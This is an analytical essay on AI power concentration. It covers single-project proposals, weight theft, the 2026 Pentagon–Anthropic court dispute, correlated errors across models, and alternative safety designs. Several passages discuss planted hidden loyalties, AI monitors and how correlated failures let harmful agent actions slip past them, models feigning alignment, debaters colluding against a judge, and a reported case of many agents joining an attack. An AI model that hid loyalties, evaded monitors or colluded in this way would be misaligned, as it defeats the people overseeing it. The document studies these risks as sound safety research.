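Alignment research alone doesn't remove the danger, because an aligned system would also serve a developer who wanted a coup. Interpretability could help more directly by exposing a model's secret loyalties. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, teams looked for an objective that had been planted in a model, and the only team that failed to find it could only send prompts, as an ordinary customer can. Better methods for finding hidden loyalties will therefore do little good unless someone independent of the developer can use them on the most capable models.

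### Proposals for a single project

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI, mainly because of competition with China. The original Manhattan Project was the secret American government program that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The commission's recommendation was less centralised than the name suggests. It included long-term contracts and funding for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, so a government could follow it and still have several frontier developers.

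A true merger would combine the developers' chips. Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 give the five leading American developers together about 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI alone, although they used much of it to serve customers. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines whether a merger would help the United States stay ahead of China. A bigger lead would let the country slow down later, when its systems became dangerous. But a large official project would probably be more bureaucratic and have fewer competing ideas, and China might respond by merging its own developers. Politicians who had justified the project as a race against China might also find it hard to stop when it was close to its goal.

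International proposals usually take as their model CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, whose member countries share the cost of particle accelerators that few could afford alone. Some people who call for a "CERN for AI" want a shared laboratory that would work alongside companies, while others want it to have a monopoly. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, with its members banning all other such work. CERN offers little guidance on enforcing such a ban, because physicists never had to stop anyone else from building an accelerator. The consortium's members would have to inspect data centres at home and decide what to do about countries that refused to join.

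Forethought doubts the claim that a merger is inevitable, which some people use to argue for designing a good one early. It does accept that a planned merger would be better than a hasty one. Higher costs favour fewer developers but don't necessarily leave only one. If training a frontier system cost $100 billion and the market was worth $250 billion, two developers could split the revenue equally and both make a profit. Governments can also get involved in other ways, such as through defence contracts, and competition law normally works against monopolies.

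Forethought's best guess is that a single Western project would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, though its researchers call this very uncertain. They also think that whether to centralise matters less than how well either option is carried out. One design would limit the central project to the first stage of training and to safety testing. Many companies could then adapt its models and compete to sell them. This would spread the benefits much more widely than a closed project would, but the companies would all depend on one organisation for the next model.

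### Stealing the weights

A trained model is a file, and a thief who copies it gets the result of the training without paying for it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The thief could remove the model's safeguards by training it further. Running many copies would still take many chips, so a foreign government could do more with a stolen model than a criminal gang could.

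Merging would leave fewer places to break into. Suppose there are five developers with equally capable models. Four have good security and a 2% chance each of losing their weights in a given year, but the fifth is careless and has a 20% chance. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.98⁴ × 0.8,

or about 26%. A single project would be safer as long as its own chance was below that. It could also spend more on security than any of the five, and a close relationship with the government would give it access to the best official protection.

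But Forethought expects a single merged project to attract more serious attacks from thieves, and sooner, before it has finished building its defences. A very large project would also have more staff to bribe and more buildings to guard.

Most of the security benefit may be available without a merger. If the government made the careless developer in the example as secure as the others, the chance of a theft would fall from 26% to under 10%. To be safer, a single project would need a lower risk than that, even with attackers focused entirely on it. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published good estimates of the real ones, but the example shows that the security case for merging depends on why some developers are careless. If a government could secure one project but lacked the money or staff to secure five, merging would be the better choice.

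Forethought concludes that a merger would protect better against theft by weaker attackers than by China. Criminals might give up if the target became much harder to steal from, but China's government is among the most capable attackers and would have a stronger reason to try.

A theft from a single project could give the thief abilities that nobody outside the project had tested or prepared for. If several developers were equally advanced, stealing from one would let the thief catch up with all of them, but other organisations would still have similar systems to use for defence.

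Rivals could also attack the project instead of copying its work. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, which argues for spreading AI development widely, points out that a country might strike first if it thought one project was about to give its owner control of the world. Sabotaging the only American developer could stop the country's AI development, while sabotaging one of five would slow it a little. A merger would therefore make an attack more tempting, even to a country with no hope of stealing anything.

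Strong security also conflicts with oversight. The easiest way to protect a model is to give very few people access to it, which keeps out auditors and worried employees as well as spies. Senior executives can usually get around such rules. Forethought wants security that also stops executives from secretly using an unrestricted model, for example by making changes to its training visible to several people. This would be especially hard to ensure in a secret government project, which could refuse outside inspection on grounds of national security.

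### Who could remove the leaders and inspect the models

A single project could belong to a company, one government or several governments. Each form gives different people the right to dismiss its leaders and examine its systems.

| | Who could remove the leaders | Who could inspect the models | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private monopoly | The board, and shareholders through it | Regulators and auditors, as far as laws or contracts allow | Customers, staff and governments have nowhere else to go |
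| Government project | The head of government; a legislature could also cut its money | Cleared officials and legislators | The person who can dismiss the leaders may be the one misusing the project |
| International body | Member governments, by vote | Experts from the member countries | The country that hosts the chips could seize them |

The legal right to remove a leader can be ineffective in practice. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Almost all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within a week. The staff won because OpenAI couldn't operate without them and they had another employer to go to. Employees could use the same power against a chief executive who gave them an illegal order. They would lose that power if there were only one developer and its AI systems did most of the work, because the developer would have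 little need for their labor and no rival could hire them.

A government project would be easier to bring under democratic control at first, because elected politicians could write its rules and choose its director. But it would put the strongest AI systems and the armed forces under the same head of government. Forethought notes that a government works more closely with one project than it could with several, so the government and the project become less independent of each other. The project's director might be dangerous too, even with good intentions. In a fictional example from Forethought's report on coups, the head of a national project secretly makes its systems loyal to himself because he fears that military officials will turn them into weapons.

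An international body would be the hardest for any one politician to capture, because leaders from several countries would have to agree. But agreement takes time, and the body's members might fail to act on a warning. Splitting the body's chips between countries, so that no member could run the strongest model alone, would make seizing them less useful, but it would also make the project slower and more expensive.

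All three forms could have good rules, but Forethought argues that rules are easier to abandon than competition. A company with rivals sells access to its models because it would lose business otherwise. A single project would do so only while its leaders kept to the policy, and it isn't clear who could hold them to it once they had the most powerful technology in the country.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

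The American government and Anthropic fought publicly in 2026 over who decides what a military AI system may do. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits and couldn't see how the Pentagon used the model, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

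In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to put Claude to "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, one on killing without human control and one on surveillance. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for the first, and that existing law wasn't written for the kind of surveillance AI makes possible.

On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security and excluding it from defence work, or treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

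Anthropic refused on 26 February. Amodei (2026) noted in the company's public reply, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, that Anthropic had been the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day.

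Replacing Claude took longer than finding another supplier. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic and the Department of War* that Maven, a system the software company Palantir supplies to the military, relied entirely on Claude. The Pentagon gave itself six months to remove the model. According to the Internet Governance Project's *What Everyone Is Missing About Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026), the Pentagon used Claude in an attack on Iran less than 24 hours after the president's ban.

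### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. The California court ruled for the company on 27 August 2026. The law in that case covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system, and Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic didn't fit that description. Once the Pentagon had a copy of Claude, Anthropic couldn't alter it or switch it off. Lin also found that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism. She accepted that the Pentagon was free to buy its AI elsewhere.

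The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result on 25 September, ruling two to one under a broader 2018 law (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The majority read that law as covering the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product so that it stops working as the buyer needs, whatever the motive. Anthropic had no remote off switch, but it decided how each new version of Claude would behave, and the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The majority also held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

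Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered deliberate subversion, not a supplier that openly enforced limits on how its product was used. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

The California ruling cancelled one designation and left the other in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the second case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the decision gives the government "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear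 the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The Pentagon has a reasonable argument about its dependence on AI suppliers. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objects that the California court gave too little weight to the uncertainty when a supplier of essential military AI keeps control over lawful uses. Armed forces can't easily plan to use a product if its maker might prohibit part of the mission. An elected government also has a better claim than a company to decide military policy.

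But that argument supports changing suppliers, which nobody disputed. It doesn't explain why other contractors should have to stop all business with Anthropic, or why officials kept negotiating with the company and later worked with it on its Mythos model.

Part of the dispute came from ignorance of how AI models work, which interpretability research is meant to reduce. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other such model, so its case there depended on whether it trusted the company. If the Pentagon could check what a model would do by examining its internals, it would have less need to trust the supplier.

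### What rival suppliers changed

Because other developers could supply the Pentagon, Anthropic could refuse without leaving the armed forces without AI. This made it easier for Lin to treat the case as one about punishment. If Anthropic had been the only frontier developer, the government would have had a much stronger reason to compel it under the Defense Production Act.

The same competition made the refusal less effective, since the Pentagon could look for another company that would accept its terms. The government needs only one developer to agree. If each developer had an even chance of refusing a particular use of its models and decided independently, a sole developer would block that use half the time, while five would all refuse only about 3% of the time.

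Having several AI developers guards against some abuses of power much better than others. One honest rival is enough to expose a hidden loyalty in another developer's model or to offer customers an alternative, and more developers make it likelier that such a rival exists. But refusing to help a government misuse AI works only if every capable developer refuses, which is harder to achieve when there are more of them. This should reassure people who mainly fear a company's power over the state, while those who mainly fear that the state will use AI against its own citizens should put more trust in laws, which can bind every supplier at once.

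### Rivals that depend on the same people

Separate companies can still be unable to act independently if they share investors or suppliers. Google owns part of Anthropic and competes with it. Microsoft, a major shareholder in OpenAI, agreed in November 2025 to invest in Anthropic as well. Nvidia supplies chips to much of the industry. An investor with shares in two developers gains little when one ruins the other's reputation, and might prefer them to settle their differences privately.

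The government's influence is more worrying. Hegseth's order of 27 February applied to any company that does business with the military, which includes Amazon and Google, two of Anthropic's main suppliers of compute. Taken literally, it would have stopped them from renting chips to Anthropic and could have closed a leading developer within weeks. The California court held that Hegseth had no authority to impose this boycott. The episode still showed how a government could cripple a developer through its suppliers, and the US government would have the same power over any American rival that depended on similar ones.

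Other evidence suggests that competition does produce some independent scrutiny. In a memo leaked in March, Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the safeguards in OpenAI's Pentagon agreement were "safety theater". Amodei had an interest in criticising a competitor, but also knew enough about the technology to judge the safeguards. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting as individuals, filed a brief in the appeals court supporting Anthropic against their employers' customer. They could do this more safely because AI companies still compete to hire them.

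Rival developers are only partly independent of each other and of the state. They can criticise each other and hire each other's staff, and they have commercial reasons to do both. But they offer little protection against the American government, because they all operate under its laws and mostly depend on suppliers it can pressure. Courts, Congress and developers in other countries matter more for that purpose.

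### When nobody can stop a dangerous project

Dispersed power also has a serious weakness. If one of five developers discovers that its new system is too dangerous, it can stop its own work but not the other four developers'. If there were only one project, a single decision could stop all development. The case for plural development depends on rivals restraining a reckless developer, but if they can do that only by building something equally powerful, they add to the danger.

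Wider access to AI also helps people without a developer's backing. *Mythos and AI enabled coups* argues that other companies will soon match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, and that open models eventually will too. A small group without much expertise could then disrupt important computer systems at a politically sensitive moment. Keeping these abilities in one developer's hands would make such an attack less likely, but it would also give more power to whoever controlled them.

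The reply is strongest against having several developers with no common authority. A government can have the power to stop developers without owning any of them. Forethought suggests that several projects could continue if they needed a central body's approval before training significantly more capable systems. That body could halt a dangerous project, but it would have no advanced AI of its own to use to seize power. It could still approve its friends' projects and block their competitors, so developers would need the right to appeal to courts that could overrule it.

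Whether this is good enough depends partly on how likely people think developers are to lose control of AI. Forethought's researchers put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many of their colleagues do, so they think even a merger that worked perfectly would reduce the risk by less than 10 percentage points. They say that a much higher estimate of the risk could change their view. In Gan's model of the race, the risk starts at 25%, and replacing three racing developers with one reduces it by 21 points. Someone who accepted that figure might tolerate a considerably higher risk of dictatorship.

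But Gan's common rule achieves the same reduction without merging the three developers. The case for a merger is therefore strongest if governments can't make such a rule work. A government too weak or divided to enforce limits on three companies might also struggle to control the single, much more powerful organisation that replaced them.

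## Whether similar models fail together

Having several developers may protect people from one developer's mistakes as well as its ambitions. If one company's AI system misses a flaw in a program, another company's system may find it. But models trained in similar ways on similar text may miss the same flaw, and each additional system can also cause harm. The safety gained from having several developers depends on how often their systems fail together and whether a single failure is enough to cause the harm.

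### The arithmetic of joint failure

Suppose two systems each fail with probability *p*. Write 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, so that each result has an average of *p* and a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). The product of the two results is 1 only when both systems fail, so its average is the probability of a joint failure. The covariance is that probability minus *p*², and the correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the variance. Rearranging gives

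P(both fail) = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

The probability that at least one fails is 2*p* minus this amount, because adding the two failure rates counts every joint failure twice.

If two systems each fail 10% of the time and their failures are unrelated (ρ = 0), both fail 1% of the time and at least one fails 19% of the time. At a correlation of 0.6, both fail 6.4% of the time and at least one fails 13.6% of the time.

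Diversity is valuable when a second system can catch the first one's mistakes. If one model monitors an agent's commands for signs of an attack, harm occurs only when the agent misbehaves and the monitor misses it. If each has a 10% chance of failing, the risk of harm is 6.4% when the two are similar and 1% when their failures are unrelated. But if either system could cause the harm alone, for instance by escaping its developer's control, diversity raises the risk from 13.6% to 19%.

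Similarity makes failures more likely to happen together but doesn't change their average number, which is 0.2 in both cases. That is worse when two simultaneous failures do more than twice the damage of one, as when every hospital in a country loses its software on the same day. It is better when one failure would already be a catastrophe, because the chance of at least one failure is lower.

With *n* developers whose failures are unrelated, the probability that at least one fails is

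1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each developer has an independent 1% chance of a disaster in a given year, the total risk is 2.0% with two developers, 4.9% with five and 9.6% with ten. To bring the total for five down to 1%, each would have to cut its risk to about 0.2%.

Rivals might also contain each other's failures. If they stop a share *c* of these failures before serious harm occurs, and *p* is small, the total risk is about *np*(1 − *c*). This is lower than a single developer's risk only if *c* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*, so two developers would have to stop more than half of each other's failures, and five would have to stop more than 80%. Rivals might manage that with a hidden loyalty if they could find it before an army bought the system, but they can't with a stolen model, because the thief keeps the copy.

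Larger groups can fail together much more often than the figures for pairs suggest. Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, explains this with a model in which some problems defeat every system at once, while each system also makes unrelated mistakes of its own. For five systems that each fail 10% of the time, the model gives these results:

| Cause of the failures | All five fail | At least one fails |
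|---|---|---|
| All unrelated | 0.001% | 41% |
| Half from a shared cause | 5% | 27.5% |
| All from a shared cause | 10% | 10% |

In the middle row, adding more systems would never bring the probability that all of them fail below 5%.

### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In a second set of 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

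Shared errors make AI systems unreliable judges of each other, because a judge that makes a particular mistake will mark the same mistake as correct in another model's answer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which nine models judged the answers of 39 others without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled its own, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 after controlling for the judged models' accuracy. One Qwen model gave a smaller Qwen model 71% and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the test, by 51% to 41%. A developer that checks a new model with its previous one will therefore probably get scores that are too high.

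Using a panel of judges helps less than the number of judges implies. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as its best member, while a simulation of independent judges with the same individual weaknesses reached about 94%. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and people often disagree about such sentences, so some of the shared "errors" may have been defensible readings.

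The result was similar in *SynthAVE* (2026), which tested 21 judges, each a different combination of model and prompt, on labelling products for online shops. Together, the judges were worth about 2.6 independent votes, although the panel beat every individual judge. The average correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families.

These two correlations give a rough idea of how much a second developer helps as a check. If each model misses 10% of faults, two models from the same family would both miss 5.8%, and two from different families would both miss 4.1%. Using another company's model helps, but 4.1% is still far above the 1% that two independent models would both miss. At a correlation of 0.34, two models count as 1.5 independent votes, five as 2.1 and ten as 2.5, and adding more would never bring the total to 3. Reliability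 is therefore a good reason to have a second and third developer, but adding a tenth would improve it very little.

### Problems that defeat every model

Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All the models failed the same 17 problems (5.2%), more than twice the share predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. On 63 hard programming problems, 18 models all failed the same five. Automatic marking could explain some of these cases, since an error in the answer key would make every model appear to fail.

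At least one model answered each multiple-choice science question correctly. But when Chen removed the answer options from 79 of these questions, all the models failed the same ten. When dozens of models choose from a list of options, at least one is likely to pick the right answer by luck, so multiple-choice tests can make a group of models look safer than it is. Much of the work people want AI systems to check, such as a long program or a research plan, has no list of options.

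Adding a different model can make the group worse. Chen formed all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models and took a majority vote in each. On average, the vote scored 10 percentage points below the group's best member on the harder test and 2 points below on the easier one, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one. But among models of similar quality, three different models beat three answers from the best one by an average of 2.7 points.

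Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separated the effects of accuracy and diversity. They tested 15 open-weight models on five sets of claims and measured how often two models accepted the same false claim. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the models' beliefs, this share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

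The formula for joint failure shows why the gain was so small. If two models each accept 25% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept the same false claim 13.0% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 cuts this to 11.1%, while keeping it at 0.36 and lowering each model's error rate to 20% cuts it to 9.8%. When the difference in correlation is this small, a more accurate checker can easily help more than one whose errors are less correlated.

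Gorbett and colleagues also tested whether looking inside the models would reveal mistakes that their answers did not. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read from a model's activations whether it represented a claim as true. Two models jointly accepted 9.1% of false claims when the researchers used probes, compared with 13.3% when they used the models' answers. The whole improvement came from greater accuracy. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as the errors in the answers (0.28 against 0.25), so this kind of interpretability did not make the checks more independent.

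A simpler test can find some shared errors without an answer key. A researcher asks a model whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether 61 is larger than 72. A model that says yes to both must be wrong once, and two models that do this share an error. The test can't detect a model that gets both questions wrong, because the two answers are consistent. Training models to be consistent would therefore make the test less useful unless it also made them more accurate.

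### Different companies, similar models

Models from different companies can still fail in the same way. In Kim and colleagues' data, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public statement linking the two, so a user could have mistaken what was effectively one check for two independent ones.

Models shared more errors when they came from the same company or had the same basic design. More worryingly, more accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and designs differed. Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models when they compared each one with similarly accurate models from other developers. Question difficulty explained little of the trend, which was stronger in models trained to follow instructions.

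Neither study established the cause. The most likely explanations are that developers train on much of the same public text, copy each other's published methods and buy similar data for post-training. Some also train models on a stronger model's outputs (distillation), which can pass on that model's mistakes.

More recent measurements disagree about how similarly Claude and Gemini fail. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. It found an average error correlation of 0.77, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini. The usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. Events that surprise everyone push all forecasters' errors in the same direction, which may partly explain the high correlation. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) measured how far models departed from the requirements of 62 tasks.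 The average correlation was 0.90 among a group of other models, but only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini.

The second study is small, and the two studies measured different kinds of error. But they suggest that two models can fail together on one kind of work and separately on another. A government that wants one company's model to check another's should measure the models' shared failures on the work it plans to give them.

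Similarity in models' writing is a poor substitute for measuring whether they fail together. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that models from many companies give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests, such as one for a metaphor about time. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models, and 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. They also found that much of the similarity in the original paper arose because the answers responded to the same request. Even when two answers expressed different ideas, between 20% and 32% of pairs exceeded the original paper's similarity threshold. The original paper's pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so some unexplained similarity remains, but nobody had collected human answers for comparison.

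Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, found that shared text patterns are a better warning sign that models will fail together. They collected 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended requests and measured how well a compression program could shrink two models' answers together. If the second answer adds little to the compressed size, the two answers share patterns, regardless of their meaning. After allowing for length and the mix of characters, pairs of models with fewer shared patterns were less likely to give the same wrong answers on ten unrelated tests. The average correlation between difference in patterns and shared errors was modest, at −0.22, but it was negative on all ten tests. Differences in meaning predicted no further reduction in shared errors.

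Groups of five models chosen by this method gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers under majority vote than equally capable groups. The improvement is small, but anyone who can send prompts to the models can use the method.

Agents that run on the same or closely related models probably vary the least. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents on a shared message board joined the same attack on Hugging Face.

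### Different ways of building AI

If companies that use the same methods share the same faults, the remedy may be to use different methods. Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues made an early case for this in *How AI Fails Us* (2021). They objected that the leading companies all wanted to build autonomous systems that would outperform people, and that this goal put huge sums under the control of very few engineers. Microsoft, for example, had invested $1 billion in OpenAI, which developed GPT-3 with about 150 employees. By this standard, five companies pursuing the same goal still count as only one approach.

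Siddarth and colleagues wanted funders to support many kinds of technology that help people work together, such as Wikipedia and Taiwan's online tools for public debate. They also doubted that the companies' approach would deliver what it promised, but AI systems have since become far more capable than their argument implied. That success makes their concern about depending on one approach more pressing, because a flaw in today's methods would now affect much more of the economy.

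*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) argues from the history of science that groups whose members think differently search more widely and don't settle on an answer too early. They can also leave bold guesses to some members and careful checking to others. For decades most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on excess acid, and one influential study in the 1950s seemed to rule out bacteria. A few researchers kept working on bacteria, and in the 1980s they turned out to be right.

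Interpretability may have had a milder case of the same problem, if Cammarata is right that most researchers gave up on individual neurons too early. The field would have taken longer to discover any such mistake if every team had followed the leading theory.

But Singer and Garzino Demo recommend diverse teams of AI agents, which one company could build by itself, so their argument supports variety in methods more than it supports having many companies. Chen's majority votes also suggest that variety alone isn't enough, because a group has to recognise when its unusual member is right.

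### Which safety methods share weaknesses

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider how likely alignment techniques are to fail together. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail at once in one of every ten billion cases if their failures were independent. If they always failed together, all ten would fail 10% of the time, the same rate as a single safeguard.

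Dung and Mai compared seven alignment methods against seven conditions that might make them fail, such as a sudden jump in capability or a model that pretends to be aligned during training. The three methods easiest to add to today's models share almost all their weaknesses. These are training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. All three adjust a model that has already learned most of its abilities, and all need a supervisor that can recognise good work.

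Other combinations look better, such as debate between AI systems and changing a model's internal representations, which have nearly opposite strengths. Debate might expose a model that was only pretending to be aligned, but it could fail if the debaters cooperated against the judge. According to Dung and Mai, the main weakness the two techniques share is that what a model learns in training might not carry over safely to new situations. The same problem limited the alignment training in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments.

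Their comparison rests on judgement rather than measured failure rates, so it can't show how much safer any combination would be. It does suggest that funders would do better to ask which method is most likely to work when the others fail than which is most likely to work overall.

Suppose today's methods have a 30% chance of failing. A similar new method works half the time overall, but in only 10% of the cases where today's methods fail. A very different one works 20% of the time, whether or not today's methods fail. Adding the similar method lowers the chance that everything fails to 27%, while adding the different one lowers it to 24%, so the different one is the better investment even though it works less often by itself.

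### Scientist AI

Scientist AI, a design from Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, is the best-known attempt to make AI safer by building it differently. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that explains the world without acting in it. The system has a world model, which generates theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities.

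Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, who also work on the project, describe agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and the means to act. Scientist AI is meant to have a lot of intelligence and as little as possible of the other two. One danger is that a prediction can change what it predicts, as a forecast might change an election. The designers therefore want the system to make its predictions about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence.

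Besides helping scientists, Scientist AI could act as a guardrail for ordinary agents. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that probability was too high. Its different design could be most useful in this role. Suppose 10% of an agent's actions are harmful. If its monitor also fails 10% of the time, and the correlation between their failures is 0.6, then 6.4% of the agent's actions are both harmful and undetected. With a monitor that failed 20% of the time, but independently of the agent, that figure would be only 2%.

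No one knows whether Scientist AI's failures would be unrelated to an ordinary agent's. It would probably learn from much of the same human writing, so it might not recognise a danger nobody had written about. Dung and Mai also warn that a sufficiently intelligent system might develop goals anyway, or manipulate people just by answering their questions. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (July 2026) announced a mathematical argument that such a predictor could be honest and have no goals of its own. As with the proofs Resolution hopes for, the argument's value depends on how well its assumptions fit the trained system.

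Capability and funding are the more immediate problems. Dung and Mai expect Scientist AI to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so a company that adopted it would risk falling behind. They think a public project would be better placed to pursue it. LawZero had raised $30 million by June 2025, enough to pay its 15 staff and cover other costs for about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). Nvidia has since donated computing resources, which LawZero (2026) called essential for training and evaluating the system's main parts at scale.

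Investors fund unusual technical approaches when they expect a product. Yann LeCun's company, AMI, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 to build AI that handles the physical world better than chatbots do, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). That is 34 times what LawZero had raised at its launch. Markets can therefore supply some technical variety, but investors have little reason to choose designs whose main advantage is safety.

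### Formal verification

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to check that a system obeys a rule in every situation its designers have described. The largest public programme for applying it to AI safety is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million project of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).

To control a power grid, for example, engineers would first write a world model, a mathematical description of how the grid behaves and how uncertain they are about it. They would then write a specification, such as a limit on how much current any line may carry. An AI system would design a controller for the grid and produce a proof certificate, an argument that the controller obeys the specification in that world model. A much simpler program could check the certificate quickly, so nobody would have to trust the AI system.

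Such a check fails for different reasons than a language model does. A monitor based on a language model might overlook a dangerous command or be persuaded to allow it. Persuasion can't change a correct proof, but the proof offers no protection if the engineers left something out of the world model or forgot to forbid a particular disaster. The approach suits systems with clear rules, and it isn't obvious how to specify good medical advice. ARIA's *Funded projects* now describes the goal as using many AI agents to model and verify critical computer systems and the physical equipment they control, which is narrower than making every AI system safe.

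### How thinly to spread the money

Funders can't support every approach well. Suppose a foundation has $100 million and ten unrelated ideas to choose from. If each idea has a 5% chance of success with $10 million, funding all ten gives a 40% chance that at least one works. But if each idea needs $50 million to have any chance, and that amount gives it a 20% chance, ten $10 million grants achieve nothing, while two $50 million grants give a 36% chance that at least one works.

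Mathematical theory is closer to the first case. ARIA divided its theory work among more than a dozen small teams, and some of their projects have now closed. Scientist AI is closer to the second, because researchers can't find out whether it competes with ordinary models until someone has trained a large version. A sensible funder would start with small grants for many ideas and then concentrate on the few that pass an early test. However, the test may favour methods that improve today's models quickly, and so eliminate approaches that were worth including because they were different.

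Some methods also can't be combined. Dung and Mai note that most common alignment methods can be added to an existing model, while Scientist AI needs its own design and training. They still see value in keeping such methods in reserve, in case a serious flaw appears in the usual ones. These methods will be useful then only if people have kept developing them, which means paying a team for years to work on something that may never be needed.

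Finally, the way funders choose projects can also cause those projects to fail together. So many organisations depend on Coefficient Giving that a mistaken assumption by that funder could leave the same gap in all their work. A second large funder with different advisers might add more variety than ten more grants from Coefficient Giving.

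## Ways to keep development plural, and their costs

A government that wants several independent AI developers has to work against economic forces that favour a few very large ones. It can help new developers start, fund some itself, or stop the leading developers from buying or shutting out their rivals. Each method has drawbacks, and some methods conflict with safety rules the same government may want.

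### Why a few companies lead

Developers pay most of the cost of a frontier model before they sell access to it. Suppose each has to spend *F* a year to stay at the frontier, and customers pay the industry *R* a year beyond the cost of serving them. The market can support at most *R*/*F* developers. If *R* is $500 billion and *F* is $100 billion, it can support five. If *F* then grows tenfold while *R* grows fourfold, it can support only two.

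User feedback also helps the leaders. A developer with many users sees more of its model's mistakes and can train the next version to avoid them, which attracts more users. But extra data brings diminishing returns. If β in Tsoy's cost formula is 0.3, a rival with a tenth of the leader's data has only twice the leader's penalty for imperfect training.

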